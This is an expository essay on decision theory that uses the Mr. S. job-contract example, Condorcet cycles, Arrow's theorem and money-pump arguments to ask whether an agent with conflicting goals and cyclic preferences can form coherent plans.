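# Conflict among an agent's sub-goals, cyclic preferences and the possibility of coherent plans

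## Preferences, goals and sub-agents

Decision theory studies how agents, which may be people, animals, firms or machines, choose among options and how they ought to choose. Most of the theory assumes that an agent's preferences form a single ranking from best to worst. Real agents usually have several goals, however, and these often conflict. Someone looking for work may want both good pay and prestige, but the best-paid job may be the least prestigious. The agent has to combine the rankings based on each goal, and some ways of doing so result in cyclic preferences, in which the agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Such an agent has no best option among the three, and it is not obvious how it could make a plan and carry it out.

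### Preferences and utility

A preference is a comparison, such as liking tea more than coffee; simply liking tea is not enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes preferences as comparative evaluations that are subjective because they belong to an agent, which may be an individual or a group. "Anna prefers tea to coffee" is therefore a different claim from "tea is better than coffee".

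Strict preference and indifference are usually defined in terms of the relation "ranks at least as high as". Anna strictly prefers tea to coffee if she ranks tea at least as high as coffee and does not rank coffee at least as high as tea. She would then give up at least a little, perhaps a penny, to get tea instead of coffee. She is indifferent between two options if she ranks each at least as high as the other. Most people are indifferent between two identical tins of soup, but a dent in one is enough to make them prefer the other.

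An agent can lack a preference between two options without being indifferent between them. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, a book that defends the standard rules of rational preference, gives the example of someone who cannot compare an apple with an orange because their qualities are too different. He calls this a preferential gap. It differs from indifference in how the agent responds to small changes. If the apple is slightly bruised, a person who was indifferent will now take the orange, while a person with a gap still cannot compare the two. The distinction needs a test of this kind because, as Gustafsson points out, an agent with orderly preferences would behave exactly as before if it swapped every indifference for a gap and nothing else changed.

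Gaps in a person's preferences have different causes. She may not know enough about the options, in which case more information would close the gap. Or the options may differ in ways that she cannot compare at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of choosing between the destruction of the pyramids at Giza and the extinction of the giant panda.

An agent's preferences are complete, or without gaps, if for any two options the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. A diner who could put every dish on the menu in order, with ties allowed, has complete preferences over the menu, even if she has not yet done so. *Money-Pump Arguments* treats a preference as a disposition to arrive at a certain mental ranking if one were to compare the options, and likens this to a calculator, which stores no list of sums but can work out any of them. On this view, the diner's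 preferences have a gap only if she would still fail to rank two dishes after comparing them, not merely because she has never thought about them.

A person's preferences are transitive when both preference and indifference carry over from one comparison to the next. For example, if she prefers the train to the bus and the bus to driving, she also prefers the train to driving. Comparisons of height work the same way, which is partly why transitivity seems natural. But transitivity can fail even when preferences do not form a cycle. Suppose a coffee drinker cares only about taste, and can taste a difference of two lumps of sugar but not one. She is indifferent between one lump and two, and between two and three, but she has a sweet tooth and prefers three lumps to one. Her preferences are intransitive because her indifference does not carry over, but they do not form a cycle because only one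 of the three comparisons is a strict preference.

Her preferences become cyclic if she also wants to limit her sugar and takes the cup with less whenever she can't taste the difference. She then strictly prefers one lump to two, two lumps to three, and three lumps to one.

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome so that the agent prefers whichever outcome has the higher number. For someone who likes lemon ice cream best, then vanilla, then mint, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 will do, and so will 300, 20 and 1, because only the order counts. Economists once used "utility" for a quantity of pleasure. The modern function need not measure pleasure at all. (Numbers that also rank gambles have to carry more information, about how strong the preferences are.)

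Cyclic preferences have no utility function. The numbers would have to satisfy

u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A),

and so u(A) > u(A), which is true of no number.

Gaps also rule out a full utility function, in which the agent prefers one option to another exactly when it has the higher number. If the apple and the orange had equal numbers, the bruised apple would have a lower number than the orange, and she would have to prefer the orange to it, which she does not. If the numbers were unequal, she would have to prefer one fruit from the start. She can still give a higher number to whatever she prefers, as long as a higher number isn't always taken to mean a preference. With a cycle even that is impossible, since the two lines above use only the preferences themselves.

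### The three contracts

The standard example of cyclic preferences concerns an academic job. In *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I*, Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes (1955) imagined that a cynical head of department offers a Mr. S. a choice of three posts. They credited Norman Dalkey of the Rand Corporation with inspiring the example. Gustafsson opens his book with the same case.

| Contract | Post | Salary |
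| --- | --- | --- |
| A | Full professor | $5,000 |
| B | Associate professor | $5,500 |
| C | Assistant professor | $6,000 |

Mr. S. prefers A to B because A's higher rank outweighs a small difference in salary. He prefers B to C for the same reason. But he prefers C to A because the difference in salary between them, $1,000, is enough to outweigh rank.

Davidson and colleagues grant that there may be good reasons for each of the three judgements, but deny that the reasons could ever be good enough to justify holding all three. They argue that preferences are supposed to serve as a basis for choice, and that a rational choice selects an option to which the agent prefers no other. Mr. S. cannot make such a choice, because he prefers C to A, B to C, and A to B. The head of department can also exploit him by charging him a little for each swap around the cycle, a scheme that later writers named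 the money pump.

The first argument applies only to a choice from all three contracts at once, made by one particular rule. Mr. S. can choose between any two of them without difficulty.

### Four conditions that are easy to confuse

People who call an agent "conflicted" or "inconsistent" may mean that its goals compete, or that its preferences have gaps, form cycles or change over time. Any one of these can be true of an agent without the others.

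Competing goals are the most common case and the least troublesome. Philosophers distinguish partial preferences, which rank options in a single respect, from total preferences, which rank them all things considered. The order of the contracts is C, B, A by pay and A, B, C by academic rank, so the two goals conflict over every pair. A candidate can still combine them into a total preference by treating each step above assistant professor as worth a fixed sum of money and adding that sum to the salary.

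| Worth of one step in rank | Contract A | Contract B | Contract C | Resulting preferences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $400 | $5,800 | $5,900 | $6,000 | C over B over A |
| $500 | $6,000 | $6,000 | $6,000 | Indifferent among all three |
| $600 | $6,200 | $6,100 | $6,000 | A over B over C |

Every row of the table is a consistent ordering. Giving the two steps different dollar values does not produce a cycle either. To prefer A to B, the candidate must value the step from associate to full professor at more than $500. To prefer B to C, she must value the step from assistant to associate at more than $500. The two steps together are then worth more than $1,000 to her, so she must prefer A to C. A person who weighs pay against rank at a fixed rate therefore has competing goals and a utility function, given by the totals in the table. So competing goals do not entail cyclic preferences,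 and Mr. S.'s cycle comes from the rule he uses to combine his goals.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that adding up separate scores makes sense only if the aspects are independent in the right way. For instance, an extra $500 must not matter more to a full professor than to an assistant professor. The method also assumes that the candidate has a rate of exchange between the aspects.

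A candidate who has none may end up with gaps in her preferences. She cannot compare A and C, because one offers much higher rank and the other much more money. If the dean adds $20 to C, she still cannot compare them. Davidson and colleagues raised a case of this kind when they wondered whether it makes sense to ask if the Venus de Milo is better than *Don Giovanni*. They applied their rules only to sets of options that the agent can compare, which avoids the difficulty more than it solves it.

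Gaps and cycles can feel alike, since the agent dithers in both cases, but they differ in what the agent may choose. Under the earlier rule, an option is acceptable if the agent prefers no other available option to it. If the candidate has gaps between all three contracts, she prefers none of them to any other, so all three are acceptable. Mr. S.'s preferences form a cycle, so he prefers another option to each one, and none is acceptable. More generally, if the set of options is finite and the strict preferences contain no cycle, at least one option is acceptable, however many gaps there are.

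Choices can also appear cyclic because preferences change over time. Someone might prefer A to B, B to C and A to C in the spring, then have a child over the summer, need money more urgently, and prefer C to A by autumn. Her preferences were not cyclic at any moment, but an observer who recorded two choices in spring (A over B, B over C) and one in autumn (C over A) would see a cycle. Smaller changes can have the same effect, since hunger alters what people want to eat within hours.

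Davidson and colleagues saw that this makes cycles hard to establish. Mr. S. must make his three choices at different times, and each might reflect a ranking that is rational at that moment. If a preference were just a single choice, nobody could show how a person ranked three options. So they proposed to treat preferences as dispositions that last for some period, with choices as evidence for them. The evidence can be misleading, and they would withdraw the charge against Mr. S. if they learned that he had changed his mind about A and C after his first two choices.

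Their second reply, for cases where values really do shift, was to count the option at the later time as a different option. "A in spring" and "A in autumn" are then two things, and someone can prefer one of them to C and C to the other without a cycle, just as someone can prefer ripe pears to apples and apples to unripe pears. The reply is useful but needs care, because relabelling options freely can make any cycle disappear.

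### What a sub-agent is

In everyday speech, people describe such conflicts by saying that one part of them wants to take the money and another part wants the title. Kaj Sotala, a writer on multi-agent models of the mind, uses "subagents" for the idea that a mind includes many components that act independently and may each have their own goals and beliefs. He suggests that akrasia, acting against one's own better judgement, may involve disagreement among them. The comparison between a divided person and a divided city goes back to Plato.

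A sub-agent is a part of a larger agent that one can usefully describe as having goals of its own. It need not be conscious or occupy its own region of the brain or piece of hardware.

Talk of sub-agents can express a weaker or a stronger claim. The weaker claim is that a mind behaves *as if* it had parts. One can predict Mr. S.'s choices fairly well by imagining one sub-agent that cares about pay and another that cares about rank, even if nothing in his head corresponds to either. The stronger claim is that the mind literally contains distinct processes with their own goals, and that its choices result from how these processes interact. Sotala also allows for an intermediate view, in which the "parts" are passive sets of beliefs that a single system consults one at a time.

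We often can't tell from choices alone which of these readings is right. The candidate who values each step in rank at $600 could be a single agent with one utility function, or two sub-agents that long ago agreed on a rate of exchange. She would take contract A under either description. Supporting the literal claim requires evidence about how the mind arrives at its choices.

Philosophers also disagree about what preferences are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes behaviourists, who take preferences to be summaries of patterns in choice, mentalists, who take them to be states of mind distinct from the choices based on them, and functionalists, who identify them by their role in producing behaviour. A mentalist may say that a machine or an institution has no preferences, even if its choices look as though it does. Behaviourists and functionalists ask whether ascribing preferences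 to it helps to describe or explain what it does. Formal results about cycles hold on all three accounts, because they depend only on the structure of the ranking.

### The thesis and the main views of it

The thesis that an agent with inconsistent objectives cannot pursue any coherent plan is too loose to test, because "inconsistent objectives" could mean any of the four conditions. If it means competing goals, the thesis is false, because the candidate with a fixed rate of exchange can aim at contract A and do whatever is needed to get it. The thesis is most plausible for cyclic preferences, where the argument about Mr. S. extends easily from options to plans. If every plan he could make ends in one of the three contracts, then for every plan there is another whose result he would prefer. But an agent with no best plan may still be able to form a plan and stick to it, so the thesis needs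 a further argument that lacking a best plan prevents an agent from pursuing a coherent one.

Gustafsson and many other decision theorists hold that cyclic preferences are irrational, because they can lead an agent to pay for something it could have kept for free. Some writers think a conflicted mind can work as a committee whose members hold vetoes, which gives it incomplete preferences rather than cyclic ones like Mr. S.'s. Others expect that sub-agents would do better by merging, so a divided agent tends to become a single agent with one utility function. Still others think minds normally work by bargaining among lasting parts that don't eventually merge.

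## How competing goals produce cyclic preferences

Someone can rank options consistently by each of her goals and still have cyclic preferences overall. The cycle then comes from the way she combines the goals, as it did with Mr. S. She might prefer whichever option does better on more of the goals, or let one goal decide unless the options differ enough on another, or judge different pairs of options by different goals.

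### Majority rule among goals

Suppose a woman is choosing among three cars and cares about comfort, money and status. She ranks the cars separately by each goal.

| Goal | Best | Middle | Worst |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Comfort | A | B | C |
| Money | B | C | A |
| Status | C | A | B |

She then compares the cars two at a time and prefers the one that does better on more of her goals. A beats B on comfort and status and loses only on money. B beats C on comfort and money. But C beats A on money and status. Each car loses to another by two goals to one, so her overall preferences form a cycle, although none of the three rankings contains one.

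The Marquis de Condorcet discovered this pattern in 1785, with voters in place of goals. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) explains, each voter has a best option but the majority has none. The buyer likewise has a best car for comfort, one for money and one for status, but no car that is best overall.

She could force a decision by comparing two cars and then comparing the winner with the third. If she starts with A and B, A wins and then loses to C. If she starts with B and C, she ends up with A, and if she starts with C and A, she ends up with B. She always buys the car she left out of the first comparison. In *Faustian Agents*, a blog post about people whose goals have no common measure, Vienneau (2010) rejects pairwise voting within a person because the result depends on the order of the comparisons.

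Most combinations of rankings don't produce a cycle. There are six ways to rank three cars without ties, so three goals give 216 possible combinations. Only 12 of these, or one in 18, produce a cycle under majority rule.

Some choices can't produce cycles. Suppose a family man is deciding whether to take one, two or three weeks of holiday. For pleasure, longer is better; for money, shorter is better; and for family life, two weeks is best, then three, then one. Two weeks beats both alternatives by two goals to one, and three weeks beats one by the same margin, so he has a consistent ranking. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that majority voting always gives a consistent ranking with an odd number of voters if the options lie along a line and each voter has a favourite point on it, with options getting steadily worse in both directions. With three options, the middle one is then never any voter's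 worst. The three cars can't be placed along such a line because each is worst by one of the goals.

Majority rule also needs at least three goals to produce a cycle, if no goal ranks two options equally. With only two goals, any conflict is a tie, so a strict preference requires both goals to agree. Mr. S. had only two goals, so his cycle must have arisen in another way.

### Thresholds

Mr. S. prefers the higher rank when the salaries are close and the higher salary when they are far apart. We can make this rule exact by counting two salaries as close if they differ by less than some threshold, say $750.

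| Contracts compared | Difference in salary | Goal that decides | Preferred contract |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A and B | $500 | Rank | A |
| B and C | $500 | Rank | B |
| A and C | $1,000 | Pay | C |

Any threshold above $500 and up to $1,000 gives the same cycle. He ignores the $500 difference between C and B and the $500 difference between B and A, but he counts the $1,000 difference when he compares C with A directly.

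A little algebra shows what has gone wrong. Let m(d) be the weight that Mr. S. gives to a difference of d dollars, and s(n) the weight that he gives to a difference of n steps in rank. His preferences require

s(1) > m(500) and m(1,000) > s(2).

If two steps in rank count for twice as much as one, then m(1,000) must be more than twice m(500). This could not happen if he gave each salary a value and then subtracted one value from the other. The difference in value between $5,000 and $6,000 would then equal the sum of the two smaller differences, however he valued the salaries. To get a cycle, he has to weigh the differences themselves, and weigh large ones out of proportion to small ones. (The psychologist Amos Tversky later built experiments around choices with this structure.)

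Gustafsson's coffee drinker has a cycle of the same form. She prefers the cup with less sugar when two cups differ by one lump, and the cup that tastes better when they differ by two. But she can't taste a difference of one lump, whereas Mr. S. can tell that $5,500 is more than $5,000.

This makes her cycle look more excusable, but she could still avoid it by inference. Davidson and colleagues considered a series of options in which nobody can detect a difference between neighbours, although the first is clearly better than the last. They required a rational person only to accept that some neighbours must differ. The coffee drinker can likewise infer that if three lumps taste better than one, at least one of the two added lumps must have improved the taste. If she credited half the improvement to each lump and weighed it against the extra sugar, her cycle would disappear.

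### Context

The options a person faces can also affect which goal they have in mind. For example, a man planning a free weekend might visit his parents, go to the beach or go on a strenuous hike.

| Goal | Best | Middle | Worst |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Duty | Parents | Beach | Hike |
| Rest | Beach | Parents | Hike |
| Health | Hike | Beach | Parents |

When he compares his parents with the beach, the beach seems selfish and he thinks of duty, so he prefers to visit his parents. When he compares the beach with the hike, he thinks of how tired he is and prefers the beach. When he compares the hike with his parents, he remembers his mother's large lunches, thinks of his health and prefers the hike. Each preference is correct given the goal he had in mind, but together they form a cycle. The cycle comes entirely from changing goals between comparisons. If he had counted all three goals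 every time, majority rule would have put the beach first, his parents second and the hike last.

If he would reliably make the same three comparisons on any day of the month, he has three lasting dispositions that form a cycle, which is what Davidson and colleagues meant by cyclic preferences. If instead the thought of lunch temporarily altered his ranking of all three weekends, his preferences would merely have changed, like those of the person in the last section who had a child over the summer.

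In *Conflicts in Decision Making* (2015), a survey of psychological research on conflict within a person, Arlegi and Teschl argue that conflicting motivations may make a coherent preference impossible. They also quote the economist Amartya Sen, who denied that it is contradictory to choose x when the options are x and y, but y when z is also available. The two choices conflict only if we assume something about what the person is trying to do, so choices alone may not show whether a person's preferences are coherent.

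Sotala, in *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans*, describes a possible mechanism for such shifts. In one model of the basal ganglia, a part of the brain that helps select actions, different subsystems send in competing "bids" for what to do next, and the weight of each bid depends on the situation. In his example, a hungry woman in Jurassic Park keeps eating until two velociraptors charge through the window, which makes the bid for running away much stronger.

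The diner seems consistent. If a situation fixes one set of weights that applies to all her options, she can rank those options without a cycle for as long as the situation lasts. A cycle becomes possible when the weights depend on which two options she is comparing.

### Arrow's theorem

A person might hope to find a better way of combining rankings than majority rule. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no method can meet a short list of conditions that look quite modest. He was thinking of voters and societies, but the conditions are easy to restate for a person with several goals:

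- The method works whatever the rankings by the separate goals turn out to be (unrestricted domain).
- It always produces a ranking, perhaps with ties but never with a cycle (social ordering).
- If one option is better than another by every goal, the person prefers it (weak Pareto).
- No goal is a dictator, meaning a goal whose strict ranking of any two options always becomes the person's own (nondictatorship).
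- The person's preference between two options depends only on how each goal ranks those two (independence of irrelevant alternatives).

Arrow's theorem is that no method satisfies all five conditions when there are at least three options. Majority rule satisfies all but the second.

A standard proof also uses Condorcet's pattern. A group of goals is decisive if the person prefers one option to another whenever every goal in the group favours it. All her goals together are decisive, by the Pareto condition. Any decisive group of two or more goals can be split in two. Suppose the goals in one half rank the options A, B, C, those in the other half rank them B, C, A, and any goals outside the group rank them C, A, B. Both halves put B above C, so she prefers B to C. If she also prefers A to C, her preference matches the first half alone, because every other goal puts C above A. Otherwise she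 ranks C at least as high as A, so she must prefer B to A, and that preference matches the second half alone.

Either way, a smaller group has outweighed all the other goals on one pair of options. A further argument from independence and the Pareto condition extends this to every pair, so the smaller group is decisive too. We can keep splitting the decisive group in this way until it contains a single goal, which is a dictator.

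The theorem implies that an agent with conflicting goals must combine them by a method that breaks at least one condition. She may break one she does not care about, so her preferences need not be cyclic. Even if she gives up the second condition, she can avoid cycles, since her strict preferences may remain transitive when her indifference is not. Allan Gibbard showed that the only methods this makes available give each goal in some group a veto.

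### Whether the theorem applies within a person

Kenneth May was among the first to apply Arrow's theorem to individuals. Experimenters had found cycles in people's choices between pairs of options, and he explained them as the result of majority rule among criteria. In *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, May (1954) argued that utility theory cannot reflect, even approximately, people's preferences in many economic situations. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he also took Arrow's theorem to show that we should expect intransitive preferences wherever criteria conflict. That claim is stronger than the theorem supports, because a person can keep transitive preferences by giving up one of the theorem's other conditions.

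Ian Steedman and Ulrich Krause discussed the subject in a 1986 chapter, "Goethe's Faust, Arrow's Possibility Theorem and the Individual Decision-Taker". Faust complains of having two souls in his breast. In Krause's later work, as Vienneau describes it, an agent's "character" is the method by which she chooses when her rankings differ, and agents may differ in character. In *Is Individual Choice Less Problematic than Collective Choice?*, Kavka (1991) questioned the common assumption that a single person's choices raise far fewer difficulties than a group's.

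In work from 1985 and 1989, the philosopher Susan Hurley resisted applying Arrow's theorem to moral deliberation, where the "voters" are values such as kindness and honesty. Unlike a person, who can change her mind about two options, a value can rank them in only one way. If kindness favours telling a friend a comforting lie, it could not have favoured telling her the painful truth unless the facts were different. Hurley therefore saw no reason to require a method for weighing values to handle every possible set of rankings, as Arrow's first condition does.

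In *Plural Identities and Preference Formation* (2019), where the things a person must combine are her several identities, Binder gives a reason to keep the condition: the method should work for different people, whose identities may rank the options differently. This is a good reason if we want a general theory of how people form preferences, but a weaker one if we only want to know whether one person, with the goals she actually has, can rank the options in front of her.

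Other versions of the theorem apply to a single set of rankings. In place of independence, they require a person to treat two pairs of options alike whenever her goals rank the options in both pairs the same way. Suppose that comfort and status favour one car while money favours another. She must then decide every such case the same way, whether the difference in price is $10 or $10,000. Hurley also rejected the conditions behind these versions, and the car example suggests why someone might, since a sensible buyer would want to know how much money was at stake.

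Arrow thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's, so he deliberately considered only methods that use rankings. Whether his theorem limits an individual depends mainly on whether strengths of desire can be compared within one mind.

To combine her desires into a single ranking, an agent needs a common scale for them as well as a measure of each one's strength. Suppose the buyer scores two cars from 0 to 10 for comfort and for money, and one gets 9 and 4 while the other gets 5 and 7. The first car wins by 13 to 12. If she now scores money from 0 to 20, the second car wins by 19 to 17, although neither the cars nor her desires have changed. Sen proved that societies face the same problem, because even with exact measures of everyone's utility, an impossibility like Arrow's remains unless those measures are comparable with each other.

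People can probably often make the comparison, because the same person has both desires and can consider them together and ask which matters more. The job candidate who would give up as much as $600 for a step in rank has an exchange rate between her two goals. In Sotala's account, the brain has to compare bids somehow, because only one subsystem at a time can control the muscles.

But a person who reports an exchange rate may be describing the result of combining her goals, rather than something she used to combine them. Some people also refuse to name a rate. Binder mentions Joseph Raz's view that many parents would find it inconsistent with being a parent to rank their children against sums of money. Arrow's theorem applies more plausibly here than to a choice between cars, although a parent who refuses the comparison seems to have a preferential gap rather than a cycle.

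Comparability does not guarantee consistency either. Mr. S. knows exactly how many dollars separate the contracts, and he judges for each pair whether the money outweighs the difference in rank. His preferences are still cyclic because he uses this information badly. Comparable strengths make consistent methods available, but he still has to use one.

### Rules that avoid cycles

The simplest way to avoid cycles is to decide by one goal alone. If Mr. S. always decided by rank, he would prefer A to B to C, but he would also turn down an assistant professorship at a million dollars for an associate professorship at $5,500. He could instead use a second goal to break ties, as a dictionary uses the second letter to order words that share a first. This still avoids cycles, provided that only exact ties count. His original rule doesn't meet that condition, because it puts pay first but uses a $750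 threshold to treat small differences in pay as ties.

A weighted sum takes every goal into account. The person gives each option a score u₁, u₂ and so on for each goal, multiplies each score by a fixed weight, and adds up the results:

U(x) = w₁u₁(x) + w₂u₂(x) + … + wₙuₙ(x).

The totals are ordinary numbers, so ranking options by them can't produce a cycle. But the weights have to put all the goals on a common scale, and the answer may depend on the scale, as in the example of the two cars.

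Several theorems, including one by John Harsanyi, single out the weighted sum as a way to combine the parts' preferences. Danan (2022), in *Partial Utilitarianism*, describes a related result by Philippe Mongin for choices that involve risk. It assumes that each part has a utility function suited to gambles and that the combined preferences always have one too. Suppose the method of combining them is also indifferent between two options whenever every part is, and compares two options using only the parts' utilities for those two. Then it must be a weighted sum with the same weights in every case, unless it ranks all options equally.

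Danan then shows that the result fails if the parts may be unable to rank some pairs of options. A person could prefer one option to another only when it has the higher total under every weighting she considers reasonable, but then she too would be unable to rank some pairs. Or she could judge each option by its lowest total across those weightings. This would give her a complete ranking, but her preference between two gambles might change when she mixed the same third gamble into both.

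Point-scoring avoids the need for a common scale by using only the order of the options. Jean-Charles de Borda, a contemporary of Condorcet, proposed it for elections. With three options, an option gets three points for each goal on which it ranks first, two for each on which it ranks second and one for each on which it ranks third. In Condorcet's pattern, all three cars get six points, which seems fair because the conflict is symmetrical.

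The weakness of adding up points across goals is that the ranking of two options can depend on a third. Suppose a buyer with five goals is choosing between cars P and Q. P is better for comfort, status and safety, while Q is better for price and fuel economy. If the better car on each goal gets two points and the other gets one, P wins by 8 to 7. The salesman then shows the buyer a third car, R.

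| Goal | Three points | Two points | One point |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Comfort | P | Q | R |
| Status | P | Q | R |
| Safety | P | Q | R |
| Price | Q | R | P |
| Fuel economy | Q | R | P |

P now has 11 points, Q has 12 and R has 7, so the buyer switches from P to Q. She would never buy R, which is worse than Q on every one of her goals, but a salesman can get her to choose Q over P by keeping R on the lot.

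She could protect herself by scoring every car on the market, whether or not it was on the lot. But her ranking of P and Q would still depend on how they compared with other cars. If R were worse than P for price and fuel economy, P would beat Q by 13 to 12, even though the order of P and Q on each goal would be unchanged. Arrow's independence condition forbids this.

Not everyone regards that as a fault. *Individual and Social Welfare* (2022) calls the condition "an unfortunate idea" and blames it on the influence of logical positivism, whose proponents distrusted anything unobservable. A third option can also provide useful information. If R's price is between those of Q and P, that is some evidence that Q is much cheaper than P. But the evidence is weak, since R might cost only a few dollars more than Q and a few less than P, and a buyer who can see the prices doesn't need it.

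She could also grade each car as good, acceptable or poor for each goal and rank the cars by their middle grade. With an odd number of goals, this satisfies all of Arrow's conditions, restated for grades instead of rankings. But a car that is good for comfort and status gets a middle grade of "good" even if she could never afford it. The grades must also mean roughly the same thing for every goal. If the standard for "good" is much higher for comfort than for money, she learns no more from the grades than from rankings, and an impossibility result much like Arrow's applies again.

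## The case that cyclic preferences are irrational

Mr. S. could get rid of his cycle by changing how he weighs pay against rank, but so far he has little reason to, since he may never have to choose among all three contracts. The money-pump argument is meant to give him a reason by showing that in some possible situation he would pay for something he could have kept for free, even though he knew every offer in advance.

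### The dean's three trades

Gustafsson tells the story with a dean in place of the head of department. Mr. S. already holds contract A, the full professorship. The dean offers him C instead for $20, and he pays because he prefers C to A. The dean then offers B in place of C for another $20, and he pays again because he prefers B to C. Finally, the dean offers A in place of B, and Mr. S. pays a third $20. He ends up with the contract he started with and $60 less, and the dean can repeat the same offers.

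As long as Mr. S.'s preferences are strict, he can't protect himself by refusing to pay, because the dean can make the fee arbitrarily small.

In this form the argument applies only to someone who treats every trade as if it were the last. Mr. S. could also object that the dean knew which trades were coming and he did not. Anyone can lose money to a person who knows more, so the loss proves nothing about his preferences unless he knows the whole series of trades from the start.

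### Looking ahead

Suppose the dean announces all three trades before making the first. Mr. S. can then use backward induction, which means working out what he would choose at the last step and using that prediction to choose at each earlier step.

| Offer | Result if he accepts | Result if he refuses | His choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Third: A for B | A, $60 poorer | B, $40 poorer | Accept |
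| Second: B for C | A, $60 poorer | C, $20 poorer | Refuse |
| First: C for A | C, $20 poorer | A | Accept |

If he held B, he would pay to exchange it for A. Accepting the second offer would therefore leave him with A at a total cost of $60, and he would rather keep C. So he pays $20 for C and stops. He has bought a contract he prefers to his old one at a price he was willing to pay, so nobody has exploited him.

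This reasoning relies on decision-tree separability, the principle that a choice should depend only on what can still be reached from it, not on options already passed up. When Mr. S. imagines the third offer, he compares A with B and ignores that he once had A for nothing. Defenders of resolute choice, who think an agent should stick to a plan it has adopted, reject the principle. But the escape by foresight also relies on it, so someone who uses that escape can't object to the dean's next scheme for relying on it.

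### Repeated offers

Mr. S. escaped because the dean went away as soon as he refused. In *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000), the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz described a more persistent exploiter, who repeats any offer the agent turns down.

There are exactly three rounds. In each round, the dean offers C if Mr. S. holds A, B if he holds C, and A for $20 if he holds B. To keep the sums simple, only the trade back to A costs money. In the last round Mr. S. will accept whatever the dean offers, since he always prefers it to what he has.

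If he accepted the first offer, he holds C in the second round. If he accepts again, he will get B and then A less $20. If he refuses, he will keep C and then trade it for B. He prefers A less $20 to B, so he accepts. If he refused the first offer, he still holds A in the second round. Accepting now leads to C and then B, while refusing leads to C in the last round. He prefers B to C, so again he accepts.

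He knows he would give in later, so he can no longer keep A by refusing in the first round. If he refuses, he ends up with B, and if he accepts, he ends up with A less $20. He accepts, makes all three trades and pays $20 for the contract he began with.

This argument has a gap. Backward induction requires Mr. S. to predict that he would choose rationally in every situation, including those he could reach only by making a mistake. Suppose he believes that refusing the first offer is rational. Accepting it would then be a mistake, and after one mistake he might make others, turning down B twice and being left with C. If he predicts this, he expects accepting to lead to C and refusing to lead to B, so refusing is rational, as he believed. His beliefs are consistent, and the dean gets no money.

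Rabinowicz thought his pump was too short for this to matter much, because a confident agent could dismiss a single lapse as an isolated error. Dougherty (2014), in *A Deluxe Money Pump*, replied that one lapse may be enough to shake a less confident agent. Some situations in the last round come after two lapses, which are harder to dismiss as a coincidence.

### The upfront money pump

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, closed the gap by rearranging the offers so that accepting any of them ends the series. Mr. S. starts with A. The dean first offers to let him pay $20 to keep A and get no more offers. If he refuses, the dean offers him B for free. If he refuses that too, he gets a last choice between C and A.

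| Offer | Result if he accepts | Result if he refuses | His choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Third: C for A | C | A | Accept |
| Second: B for A | B | C | Accept |
| First: pay $20 to keep A | A, $20 poorer | B | Accept |

At the last step he would take C, because he prefers it to A. Refusing B at the second step would therefore get him C, and he prefers B, so he would take B. At the first step, refusing to pay would get him B, and he prefers A to B by enough to pay $20 for it. So he pays at once, though he could have kept A for free by saying no at all three steps.

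The table uses backward induction, but the same conclusion follows without any assumption about what Mr. S. would do after a mistake. Suppose that refusing to pay is rational. He then reaches the second offer without having made a mistake, so he has no reason to distrust himself. If refusing B were also rational, he would reach the third offer still without a mistake and would take C. But he prefers B to C, so refusing B would be a mistake. He must therefore take B at the second offer. So refusing to pay gets him B when he could have had A less $20, which he prefers to B. Refusing to pay is therefore not rational, contrary to what we supposed.

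The proof works because every choice that backward induction recommends leaves the agent with no further decisions. In the pump with repeated offers, accepting the first trade leads to two more decisions. If accepting it were a mistake, the proof could not establish what the agent would do next. Rabinowicz claimed in 2001 that any scheme for exploiting cyclic preferences must have this weakness, so the upfront pump is a counterexample to his own earlier view.

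The method extends to longer cycles. The dean lets the agent pay to keep its first option, then offers each of the others in turn. The dean can also raise the price. In a version with more than a hundred million possible offers, each one costs a cent more than the one that would follow it, and the agent starts by paying $1,000,000.02 to keep A. This version assumes that the agent would always pay one more cent for the option it prefers, however much both options cost. That is hard to believe of Mr. S., who earns $5,000, whereas the $20 version requires assuming much less about him.

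Dougherty had tried a different repair, which avoids backward induction. Jones prefers strawberry ice cream to vanilla, chocolate to strawberry, and vanilla to chocolate, and she owns a pint of each. An ice-cream seller offers her three trades: a pint of strawberry for a pint of vanilla and a little money, a pint of chocolate for a pint of strawberry, and a pint of vanilla for a pint of chocolate. In each trade she gets a pint she likes better than the one she gives up, whatever she does about the other two. If she accepts all three, she will again have a pint of each flavour, but less money.

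This argument is simple, but it works only for goods that a person can own several of at once. It also assumes that Jones's tastes don't depend on how much ice cream she has, and that accepting one trade doesn't affect whether she accepts the others. Dougherty acknowledged these limits. Mr. S. can't hold three professorships, so the upfront pump is the better argument in his case.

### From exploitation to irrationality

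Gustafsson agrees that paying the $20 is rational given Mr. S.'s preferences. Mr. S. knows that he would otherwise end up with B, and he prefers A less $20 to B. Gustafsson's criticism is of the preferences themselves. The dean still allows Mr. S. to keep A for free, and the only obstacle is that Mr. S. would trade A away if he got the chance.

Few people will ever meet such a dean, but Gustafsson thinks this doesn't matter, because whether someone is rational shouldn't depend on luck. He holds that preferences are irrational in every situation if they would force a person to act irrationally in some possible situation. The argument relies heavily on this principle, since someone who rejects it could accept every step of the upfront pump and conclude only that Mr. S. should avoid such deans.

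Another worry is that money-pump arguments would also imply that some rational preferences are irrational. Suppose the dean offers Mr. S. an endless series of raises. Mr. S. may stop at any point and keep what he has gained, but if he accepts every raise, he must return them all and pay a penalty. Each raise looks worth accepting, but accepting them all leaves him worse off than when he started. His only relevant preference is for more money over less, which nobody thinks irrational.

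Gustafsson replies that rationality can't require Mr. S. to accept every raise. If it did, he would foresee the penalty and refuse the first one. This answers the charge that the dean can exploit perfectly good preferences, but Gustafsson only sketches an answer to when Mr. S. should stop. Wherever he stops, he could have had more by going on a little longer. The argument therefore has to rest on the idea that it is irrational to pay knowingly for what one could have kept for free, rather than on the broader idea that every missed gain is a sign of irrationality.

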